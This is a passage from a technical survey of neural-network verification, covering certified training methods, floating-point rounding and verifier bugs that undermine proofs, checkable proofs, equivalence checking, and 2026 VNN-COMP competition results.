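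The example network shows how far apart these values can be. Suppose the correct class always scores 2.5 and the only wrong class scores y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The input is (0, 0), and each coordinate may change by up to 1.

| Value of y | Where it comes from | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the unaltered input | 0.08 |
| 1 | a weak attack that stops at (0.5, 0) | 0.20 |
| 2 | the true worst case | 0.47 |
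| 3 | linear bounds | 0.97 |
| 4 | intervals | 1.70 |

With two classes, a bound proves robustness if it gives a loss below log 2, about 0.69. This network is robust, but its interval loss is far above that value, so training keeps changing the weights. It could, for example, scale y by 0.6. The interval limit would then be 2.4, and a single pass would prove the property. But the network would also distinguish less sharply between inputs, which may make it less accurate on other data. Interval training can therefore reduce accuracy even when a network is already robust.

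Networks trained with linear bounds have consistently done worse than networks trained with intervals, although one would expect the tighter linear bounds to help because they add less error to the training loss. Melis and colleagues cite an explanation by Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter bounds make the loss less continuous and harder to minimise. Suppose a program gives the lower line of a ReLU slope 1 when u is larger than −l, and slope 0 otherwise. If l is −1 and u falls from 1.01 to 0.99, the smallest value on the line jumps from −1 to 0. Training by small steps works poorly with such jumps, whereas interval limits change smoothly enough. Training on intervals also tightens the network's interval bounds.

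### Mixing attacks with bounds

Since the attack loss is too low and the interval loss too high, recent methods aim for something in between:

- *MTL-IBP* takes a weighted average, (1 − α) × attack loss + α × interval loss.
- *CC-IBP* averages the differences between scores instead, and then computes the loss.
- *SABR* runs interval propagation on a small box around the attack's input instead of the whole region.
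- *TAPS* uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest.

In the example, MTL-IBP with α = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 1.70 = 0.35. A SABR box of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0) limits y to 1.4, which gives a loss of 0.29. Both losses are below the true worst case of 0.47, so neither is an upper bound on it. This is safe because a sound verifier, using tight bounds and branch and bound, provides the guarantee after training. The training loss only has to move the weights towards a network that the verifier can handle.

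The results are sensitive to the choice of α. Melis and colleagues lowered it in steps from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, using their own mixed loss. Ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack rose as α fell, but certified accuracy (the share of images both classified correctly and proved robust) rose at first and then dropped sharply.

The two most accurate methods of 2026 add distillation from an adversarially trained teacher. CC-Dist, by De Palma, trains the student to match the values that the teacher computes just before its last layer. In AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, the student is given an attacked image and trained to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities for the unaltered one. A separate interval loss keeps the student provable. With ordinary labels, the attack loss keeps falling however large the gap between class scores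 grows, but a teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.1, the ideal gap between their scores is log 8, about 2.1.

The table gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy, as collected by Melis and colleagues. All the networks except SortNet are seven-layer convolutional networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
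|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 67.5% / 56.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% | 26.8% / 19.8% |
| SABR | 77.9% / 63.6% | 52.7% / 35.3% | 30.6% / 21.0% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% / 64.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% | 36.0% / 27.7% |
| CC-Dist (2026) | 81.6% / 64.6% | 55.1% / 35.5% | 43.8% / 27.9% |
| AD-CERT (2026) | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% | 40.1% / 28.2% |
| SortNet | 67.7% / 56.9% | 54.8% / 40.4% | 25.7% / 18.2% |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy among the ReLU networks, and CC-Dist has the highest ordinary accuracy. The differences in certified accuracy are small. When De Palma trained CC-Dist six times, the uncertainty in its average certified accuracy was about a quarter of a percentage point at 2/255 and half a point at 8/255, so the top two may be in the wrong order. On the largest dataset, ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, CC-Dist reached 28.6% ordinary and 14.1% certified accuracy at 1/255.

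For these networks, verification is no longer the main obstacle on CIFAR-10. AD-CERT's accuracy under attack is 68.4% at 2/255 and 36.7% at 8/255, only 3.3 and 0.9 points above its certified accuracy. A perfect verifier could raise certified accuracy by at most those amounts, so further progress has to come from more robust networks. The proofs still take a lot of computing power. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) used cluster machines with four H100 graphics processors each to compute certified accuracy on colour images. Some cases also remain difficult enough to test verifiers, and Ladner and colleagues list a 2026 benchmark, "challenging certified training", with 60 problems on six networks.

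### Architectures that are easy to check

A developer can also choose an architecture for which proofs are easy whatever the weights are. A two-level lattice network computes the largest of several minimums of linear functions,

N(x) = max over groups j of (min over i in group j of (aᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

A verifier can prove that N(x) never exceeds c by checking each group separately. N(x) exceeds c only if every function in some group exceeds c at x, and one linear program per group can decide whether such an x exists. The time therefore grows with the number of groups, not the number of combinations of neuron states.

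The example network has this form already, with one function in each group:

y = max(0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂, 2x₁).

On the square, the largest values of the four functions are 0, 2, 2 and 2, which proves y ≤ 2 without splitting. A lower limit is harder to prove in general, because it is violated only if every group has a function below the limit, and there can be very many ways to choose one function from each group.

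Every ReLU network has an equivalent lattice form, but that form can be enormous. TLLVerifyBench consists of lattice networks, but general verifiers receive them as ordinary layers, so its results do not measure the speed of the special procedure for lattice networks. The approach seems best suited to controllers with few inputs.

A network can also be designed to limit how quickly its scores change. It is 1-Lipschitz, in the sense needed here, if changing every input by at most ε changes every score by at most ε. Taking the larger of two inputs stays within this limit, but adding them may not, because both may rise at once. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the gap between two scores can shrink by at most 2ε. If the highest score leads by more than that, for example by 0.07 when ε = 8/255, a single run of the network proves that the prediction is robust.

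SortNet is the best-performing network of this type for changes to individual pixels. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy is almost five points higher than any ReLU network's in the table, and its ordinary accuracy is similar. At the smaller radii, it is eight to ten points behind AD-CERT. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at 8/255, because distillation improved their certified accuracy little or not at all there. He suggests trying distillation on Lipschitz networks.

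### The price in accuracy

Training or reshaping networks so that they can be proved safe may make them worse. Melis and colleagues compared their provable students with the adversarially trained teachers, which the verifier could not prove safe on any of the ten images tested.

| Dataset and pixel change | Change in ordinary accuracy | Change in accuracy under attack | Student's certified accuracy |
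|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST), 0.1 | −0.2 points | −0.4 points | 98.5% |
| Digits (MNIST), 0.3 | −0.6 points | +0.8 points | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | −9.5 points | −4.0 points | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | −19.9 points | −5.3 points | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | −6.7 points | −2.0 points | 28.2% |

Defenders can reply that ordinary accuracy is the wrong measure for a safety-critical system, because it counts answers as correct even when a tiny disturbance would change them. Measured by accuracy under attack, the students lose much less, and on digits at 0.3 they gain. The teacher's accuracy under attack is also only an upper bound on its true robustness, since a better attack might lower it, while the student's certified accuracy is a lower bound that holds for every attack within the stated radius.

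On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 2/255, moving from interval training alone to CC-Dist raised ordinary accuracy by 14 points and certified accuracy by almost nine. But at 8/255, certified accuracy for ReLU networks has risen by about half a point, from 35.3% to 35.8%.

How much the objection matters therefore depends on the task. On handwritten digits, making a network provable lowers its accuracy by less than one point, which few developers would refuse to accept. The best certified ReLU networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 misclassify almost half of the unaltered images, which would rule them out for most practical uses despite the proofs. On ImageNet, even at reduced resolution and with changes of 1/255, the best certified network misclassifies more than 70% of unaltered images.

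## Whether the proof holds for the model that runs

A safety proof may not fully apply to the running system, even if the verified network is the one deployed or an existing model was verified without changes. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds its results. Verifiers can also contain bugs. If the verified network is a variant of the deployed one, someone must also show how much the two can differ.

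### How rounding can change a result

Most networks run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. Because of rounding, a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In exact arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 is 0.6. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. If the property is that an output never exceeds 0.6, only the left-to-right sum violates it.

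The rounding error is much larger when big numbers cancel. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. Just above 2²⁴, 32-bit numbers are 2 apart, so the computer rounds 2²⁴ + 1 back to 2²⁴ and the result is 0. Computing 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ first and then adding 1 gives 1, and so does 64-bit arithmetic. A classifier that chooses between two classes at a score of 0.5 would therefore change its answer with the order of operations or the precision.

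An ONNX model file does not specify the order of arithmetic operations, and software can compute the same convolution with several algorithms that round differently (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*). The order also depends on the hardware, the numerical library and the number of inputs processed at once, and a parallel processor may change it from one run to the next. A single ONNX file therefore represents many slightly different functions.

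A property can hold for the exact function and fail for every practical implementation of it. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never falls as x rises. But Manino and colleagues found that in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory and time, can change a network more than rounding during calculation does. Suppose two classes have the scores 0.32x and 0.28x, where x is positive, so the first class always scores higher. If the stored weights must be multiples of 0.1, both become 0.3 and the classes tie on every input. A developer can avoid this problem by verifying the network with its quantised weights. If the network also calculates in whole numbers, its additions are exact and their order doesn't affect the result. Szász and colleagues mention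 fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit, as one way to get proofs that hold in deployment.

### Networks that passed verification and then failed

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed early on, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, that floating-point error can invalidate a verifier's results. For a trained network, they found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

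A complete verifier has no safety margin, so even a tiny rounding error can make its answer wrong. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether a more cautious method would absorb the rounding. The certifier tested accepts an image as robust if the highest score leads every other score by more than Lε, where ε is the radius in Euclidean distance and L limits how quickly the lead can change. It computes in exact fractions, and its developers had formally proved it correct for networks that run in exact arithmetic.

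Murray still found false certificates for all three image classifiers he tried. In 32-bit arithmetic, they occurred at radii between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice. In 16-bit arithmetic, the radii were between 0.0004 and 0.009. At the radii normally used for these networks, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search of ordinary test images found no false certificates.

When Murray instead chose the weights to make rounding errors large, the same search refuted 24, 204 and 370 certificates on the three networks at the normal radii. For the third network, that was 7.9% of all the certificates issued. These weights lowered each network's accuracy by less than two percentage points and hardly changed the certifier's calculation. The true numbers of false certificates may be higher, because the search can miss cases.

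Szász and colleagues built digit classifiers with hidden behaviour that depends on the computing environment. One classified 98.1% of the test images correctly at one numerical precision and 0.1% at another. In a second classifier, changing the number of images processed at once was enough to cause a similar drop in accuracy. They tested eight verifiers, including MIPVerify, DeepPoly and a version of β-CROWN, and none reliably detected the behaviour that depended on numerical precision.

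Rounding therefore seems to be a small risk for a 32-bit network that a team trained itself, but a serious one for weights from an untrusted source. People who verify a model without changing it may face more of this risk, since someone else may have trained it. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot distinguish a harmless network from a manipulated one.

### Which verifiers allow for rounding

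A verifier has to allow for rounding both in the network and in its own calculations. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the tools that assume exact arithmetic for both. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, rounds the bounds it computes outwards, and its developers describe it as sound under floating-point arithmetic on CPUs. DeepPoly and the related DeepZ allow for rounding in the network as well as in their own calculations.

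Murray counts DeepPoly and DeepZ as sound for networks that run in floating point, while Szász and colleagues say neither is sound in deployment. The disagreement is mostly about what a verifier may assume. Interval arithmetic with outward rounding covers the running network if both add in the same order and at the same precision. If the order is unknown, the interval can miss a result that the network produces.

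A verifier can cover every order of addition by allowing for more rounding error. The textbook bound on the error in a sum of n numbers is about (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit arithmetic. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, the bound is about 2 × 2⁻²⁴ × 2²⁵ = 4. The exact value is 1, so the range is −3 to 5, which contains both possible results, 0 and 1, but is very wide.

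Murray's own certifier uses limits from this kind of error analysis. Increasing L would not help, because rounding can shift an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. He therefore adds a separate term and requires

lead > Lε + E,

where E limits how much rounding can change the lead anywhere within the radius. If L is 1, ε is 0.3 and E is 0.05, an image needs a lead of more than 0.35 instead of 0.3. To reduce E, the developer can run the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and measure some of the quantities that the certifier would otherwise have to estimate pessimistically.

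The table shows the percentage of test inputs that Murray could certify as robust for 32-bit networks.

| Dataset | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |

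Switching to 16-bit arithmetic lost every certificate, while 64-bit arithmetic lost none. A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 input numbers, and the unit roundoff u is 2⁻¹¹ in 16-bit arithmetic, so nu is 1.5 and the rounding error in a sum can exceed the sum itself.

The GPU version of DeepPoly lost far more. When it ignored 32-bit rounding, it could prove robustness for 41.3% of the CIFAR-10 images that the network classified correctly. This fell to 3.0% even when rounding was accounted for leniently, while Murray's certifier fell from 36.0% to 27.5%. The properties were not identical, since DeepPoly had to cover a smaller region around each image, but DeepPoly did much worse once rounding was included, despite being more precise in exact arithmetic.

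All of Murray's networks were trained to keep L small. His results are therefore a point in favour of training networks for verification. On an ordinary network, L would probably be so large that the check would certify very little.

The most faithful alternative is to translate the network into C and verify the program, including every rounding step. Manino and colleagues tried eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. With 15 minutes of processor time per problem, the verifiers answered on average 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time, so for now this approach has little use for whole networks.

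### What counts as a counterexample

Rounding also makes it hard to tell whether a verifier has found a real violation. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the same counterexample sometimes produced different outputs on different hardware. They scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to 10⁻⁶. The tolerance raised the number of answers counted as wrong from 62 to 495. All 433 additional errors were "unsat" answers that had counted as correct without the tolerance.

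Some of those answers may have been right about the original property, because a tolerance changes which inputs count as counterexamples. In the example network, the maximum of y is exactly 2, at the input (1, 0), so the property y ≤ 2 holds. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, (1, 0) would count as a counterexample even though it satisfies the property. One tool could then prove the property, another could refute it, and both would be correct under the rules.

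Ladner and colleagues describe how the organisers changed the rule for 2026. The input must now meet the input condition exactly. The organisers then run the network on it with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on a CPU and compare the result with the output condition:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that answered "unsat" receives a penalty.
- If the output misses a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still receives full points, but its answer cannot count against tools that answered "unsat".

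A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. In the example, a tool that submitted (1, 0) and a tool that proved y ≤ 2 would both keep their points.

The rule makes the scoring reproducible, but the fixed runtime also rounds. If an output can never exceed 0.6 in exact arithmetic but the runtime computes 0.6000000000000001, a verifier that correctly proved the limit for the exact network would receive a penalty. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no version of the rule can decide such cases independently of the software that runs the network. Each team also chooses a type of machine, and the organisers replay the team's counterexamples on that machine's CPU. A real product may use a different processor, so its developers should replay counterexamples on that processor.

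Borderline cases seem uncommon. Manino and colleagues translated two sets of competition problems into C, starting with 208 properties that verifiers had refuted. For 206 of them, at least one counterexample still worked in the C program. But the networks were small, and larger ones have more operations in which errors can build up.

### Errors in the verifiers themselves

Bugs in a verifier can cause much larger errors than rounding does. Competitions usually detect a false "unsat" only when another tool finds a counterexample, so test problems with known answers are valuable.

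SoundnessBench tests verifiers on problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and it has exposed bugs in three leading verifiers. Zhou and colleagues mixed these problems with ordinary ones so that developers cannot assume every property is false. In the 2026 competition's version, five tools each proved 14 of the 60 properties.

Two of the three verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, were wrong because of a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library both used to compute bounds. For layers that average small windows of an image, the library treated each window as starting where the previous one ended. The windows in Zhou and colleagues' networks were spaced differently, and on one of these networks both tools reported that they had proved all nine properties with hidden counterexamples. Comparing the two tools would not have revealed the error, so agreement between verifiers is weak evidence if they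 share code. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's errors may come from its use of an external solver, as in the 2023 competition, but the exact cause is unknown.

Other tools help to find or diagnose bugs in verifiers. DelBugV starts from a network known to make a verifier give a wrong answer and shrinks it to the smallest one that still does, which makes the bug easier to locate. ACT, an entrant in the 2026 competition, compares its bounds with values from runs of the network. If a verifier gave 1.5 as an upper bound on h₁ in the example, running the network on (1, 1) would reveal the error, because h₁ would be 2.

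SAT ReLU, the benchmark built from logical formulas, has 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without. In 2026, the simple baseline tool SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers on it and CORA gave one. The next table covers all benchmarks in the regular track. The 2025 figures come from Kaulen and colleagues and use no tolerance, and the 2026 figures come from Ladner and colleagues.

| Tool | Wrong answers, 2025 | Wrong answers, 2026 |
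|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 2 |
| ACT | did not enter | 10 |
| SuperSimple | did not enter | 14 |
| Agate | did not enter | 955 |

These counts include missing and invalid counterexamples, so they overstate the number of false proofs. Much of Agate's total, for example, came from the last-minute bug in how it handled counterexamples. The sentence classifiers of safeNLP accounted for 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 wrong answers and 54 of nnenum's 58. α,β-CROWN gave 3,164 correct answers and one wrong answer, which was on SoundnessBench.

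Vibecheck, which developers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second and gave no wrong answers. That record does not rule out a bug like the one that went unnoticed in auto_LiRPA. A way to check individual answers will become more important if people increasingly use verifiers whose code no person has fully read.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

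For a network with ReLUs, a checkable proof of an "unsat" answer can be a list of cases and, for each one, numbers by which to multiply known inequalities so that their sum contradicts the violation. In the example, the violation is y > 2.5 and every input lies between −1 and 1:

| Case | What is known about y | Inequalities to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | y = 2x₁ | 2 times x₁ ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
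| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ < 0 | y = x₁ + x₂ | x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| z₁ < 0 | y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | half of x₁ ≤ 1 and half of −x₂ ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover every input and that each sum is right. This check does not depend on how the verifier chose the splits or the multipliers. The third case also uses the upper line for a ReLU, which requires z₂ to lie between −2 and 2, so the proof must justify those limits too. If the checker uses exact fractions, rounding in the verifier can no longer lead to a false proof. At worst, rounding makes the multipliers slightly wrong and the checker rejects them.

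The main drawback is the size of the proofs. Even with complete clipping, α,β-CROWN needed 5.3 million cases for the benchmark on the stability of neural controllers. About half the cases in a tree of two-way splits are leaves, so if each leaf needed 1,000 multipliers, the proofs would contain more than 2.5 billion numbers. The verifier would have to store them, and the checker would have to repeat much of the arithmetic, probably without the speed of a GPU.

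Proof production also has to be built into a particular verifier, so it cannot test most other tools, as Zhou and colleagues note. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs for "unsat" answers as a longer-term goal for the competition.

Even a checked proof usually covers the network as computed in exact arithmetic, not the rounded arithmetic used when it runs. A theorem prover can help with rounding, but other parts of the verification may remain unchecked. Murray used the prover Rocq to check his theory of rounding errors, but the certifier that applies the theory is an unverified Python program of about 2,000 lines.

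### Carrying a proof from a variant back to the original

Suppose a developer proves a property of a variant V but wants to keep running the original network N. The proof carries over if the two outputs never differ by more than some d and the variant meets the property with at least d to spare:

if |N(x) − V(x)| ≤ d and V(x) ≤ c − d for every allowed x, then N(x) ≤ c.

For classifiers, the margin has to be twice as large. If the variant's highest score exceeds every other score by more than 2d, the original outputs the same class, because its score for that class can be at most d lower and its score for any other class at most d higher.

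Equivalence checking looks for a small d. As with two copies of one network, a verifier gets much better results if it bounds the difference directly. Take the example network and the variant

V(x) = ReLU(x₁ + 0.9x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The original's output lies between 0 and 2 and the variant's between 0 and 2.1, so bounding them separately allows a difference of up to 2.1. But the inputs to the first ReLU differ only by 0.1x₂, which is at most 0.1 in size, and a ReLU never enlarges a difference. The second neuron is the same in both networks, so the outputs differ by at most d = 0.1. A proof that the variant never exceeds 2.1 then shows that the original never exceeds 2.2, so the original satisfies y ≤ 2.5.

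In a deeper network, every layer can add to the difference. If a layer has weights W and input h in the original, and W′ and h′ in the variant, and both use the same constants, its sums differ by

W′(h′ − h) + (W′ − W)h.

The first part is the difference carried over from earlier layers, which the weights may enlarge, and the second comes from the changed weights in this layer. The method therefore works best for small changes, such as mild quantisation or a little extra training.

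A bound on how far a pruned network's outputs can differ from the original's is much less useful after drastic pruning, and similar behaviour on test data cannot replace it. For the smaller versions of the steering network DAVE-2, the only reported comparison with the original was an average difference on test images, which does not limit the largest difference on other images. The robustness proofs for those versions therefore do not apply to the original.

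Murray notes that existing methods for comparing a network with its pruned or quantised version assume that both run in exact arithmetic. His term E bounds a similar difference, between a network and its rounded execution. A developer who needs both guarantees can add the two bounds, as long as the property holds with enough margin.

The 2026 competition tested pairs of networks with the same graph only when they were about as small as the aircraft networks, and it allowed about 100 seconds per problem. Proving that two programs are equivalent, including their rounding, is harder still. Manino and colleagues cite an earlier study in which software verifiers could not prove that different matrix multiplication algorithms were equivalent for arrays larger than 10 × 10 × 10.

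The same ideas can save work when developers update a deployed model. The original example network satisfies y ≤ 2.5 with a margin of 0.5, so a verifier only needs to show that an update changes the output by at most 0.5 to prove that the property still holds.

If the change is too large for that, the verifier can reuse the old splits and recompute the bound in each case. Suppose the updated model is the variant above, with z₁ now standing for x₁ + 0.9x₂. The three cases in the proof then give upper limits of 2.1, 1.9 and 2, so the property holds without a new search. If one case had failed, the verifier would have needed to split only that case further. Reusing the splits means the verifier doesn't have to choose them again, but it still has to compute the bounds. After extensive retraining, different neurons may be unstable, and the old splits may help very little.

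## How precision and scale compare in measured results

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because each team chooses its own networks, properties and machines. The annual competition removes most of these differences. In 2026, its regular track had 3,373 problems, on networks with between a few hundred and 138 million parameters. A more precise verifier should leave fewer problems undecided.

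### Rules and placings

Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit set by the benchmark's developers. The limits within a benchmark should add up to no more than six hours, although two benchmarks in 2026 exceeded this. The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon machines of equal cost, and each team chooses either a machine with many processor cores or one with fewer cores and a graphics processor (GPU). Ten of the 13 tools in 2026 used a machine with 32 virtual cores and a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. The other three used 64 virtual cores and no GPU.

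A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so one mistake cancels 15 correct answers. Timeouts and "unknown" earn nothing, and speed earns no bonus. The best tool on each benchmark then gets 100 benchmark points, and the others get a proportional share, with a minimum of zero. Without this scaling, the safeNLP sentence classifiers would dominate the result because they make up almost a third of the problems. The highest possible total across the 24 benchmarks is 2,400.

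The table shows seven of the 13 tools, with results from Ladner and colleagues and the 2025 placings from Kaulen and colleagues.

| Place in 2026 | Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted | Share settled | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% | did not enter |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% | 3 |
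| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78% | 2 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 59% | 5 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 53% | 4 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 46% | did not enter |

Some tools did not attempt every benchmark, which lowers their share.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck mostly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8. It combines established techniques, including bound propagation with adjustable slopes, zonotopes and mixed-integer programming, with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that they think may be new. Vibecheck finished within 3% of α,β-CROWN, which has been in development for years. The two leaders use the same basic method, bound propagation on a GPU combined with branch and bound.

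NeuralSAT's fall from second to fourth is weak evidence about its precision. It settled 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP problems correctly but scored zero on that benchmark because of 86 wrong answers. Most of these were probably invalid counterexamples to properties that are in fact false. Added to its 573 valid counterexamples, the 86 errors make 659, close to the 662 properties that each of the two leading tools refuted. Without its penalties on safeNLP and SoundnessBench, NeuralSAT would have come third.

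### From 275 parameters to 138 million

The next table shows how α,β-CROWN did on 13 of the 24 benchmarks, ordered by the size of the largest network in each.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
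| Vision transformers | 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Power grids (ml4acopf) | 680,000 | up to 402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Image classifiers trained in three ways (CORA) | 1.1 million | up to 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Traffic signs | 1.7 million | up to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Computer systems (NN4Sys) | 37 million | up to 308 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
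| Lattice networks (TLLVerifyBench) | 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Generated vehicle images (cGAN) | 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network, VGG16, classifies full-size photographs. Its 18 properties cover changes to anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528 input values, and the time limits average 20 minutes. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. The other tools proved none.

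This seems to conflict with the memory limits that led Duong and colleagues to cut networks into parts, since α,β-CROWN ran out of memory in their tests on a network with less than a twentieth as many neurons. The VGG16 proofs probably fit in memory because some of the properties allow only a few pixels to change, so most neurons never switch and the verifier needs detailed bounds for only a few of them. The 18 proofs therefore show that a verifier can process a network of this size unchanged, but not that VGG16 is robust to the perturbations researchers normally test.

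Tools can refute properties at an even larger scale. A Collins Aerospace benchmark in the extended track has a network with 1.2 million inputs, and five tools found counterexamples there. Four of them refuted all six properties, so the benchmark provides no evidence about proofs with that many inputs.

### Why parameter count is a poor guide

The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and four sound tools settled all 32 of their problems. The largest vision transformer has almost 900 times fewer parameters, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 transformer problems undecided. Splitting the input region is practical when there are only two inputs, and transformers contain operations, such as the softmax, that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

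A small network can still be hard to verify. In LSNC-ReLU, the verifier has to prove that a drone's controller is stable, using a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure that must keep falling as the drone moves. The network has only 275 parameters and six inputs, but the property covers a wide ring-shaped region, and the time limit is about 27 seconds. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the properties, although PyRAT refuted eight of the 12 false ones and NNV refuted nine.

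The size of the perturbation can matter more than the number of inputs. The MetaRoom networks have 5,376 inputs and up to 7.4 million parameters, but the camera movements are so small that most pixel values barely change. Three tools settled 99 of the 100 problems. In the traffic sign benchmark, pixels can change by 1 to 15 brightness levels, and no tool proved any of the 45 properties. These networks also replace most of their internal values with −1 or +1, so a tiny change in the input can switch a value from one to the other.

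Relusplitter adds unstable neurons to a network without changing the function the network computes, which isolates the effect of those neurons. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 problems, while NeuralSAT settled 108, PyRAT 94 and NNV 57. The extra neurons may have slowed the top two tools, but both finished within the time limits.

ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's developers had removed nearly all images for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound answers. ACT was penalised for ten wrong answers on two other benchmarks. Until someone independently checks its transformer results, 123 is a safer figure for how many of these problems verifiers can prove.

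### How much precision comes from splitting

SuperSimple is a minimal baseline designed by Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers. It runs an attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits a problem into cases. It computes bounds with the same library as α,β-CROWN, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of how many proofs depend on branch and bound.

| Benchmark | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
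|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 120 | 121 |
| Slanted digits | 53 | 64 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 54 | 139 |
| Sentence classifiers | 161 | 418 |
| Aircraft taxiing (LinearizeNN) | 14 | 59 |
| Computer systems | 26 | 194 |

Bounds without splitting are precise enough for almost every proof on the malware classifiers, but they prove fewer than half of the true properties of the aircraft networks. SuperSimple also ran without a GPU, so slower hardware may explain some of the difference.

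The gap is much smaller for false properties. SuperSimple refuted 1,007 properties in total, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN. A simple attack therefore finds most of the counterexamples in the competition, and the more elaborate methods are needed mainly for proofs.

### One architecture, trained in three ways

The CORA benchmark comes closest to a controlled comparison of ordinary networks with networks trained for verification. Its nine networks share a design with seven layers of 250 neurons. The benchmark uses three datasets: handwritten digits, house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, one network had standard training, one had interval training and one had set-based training. The time limit is 30 seconds per problem.

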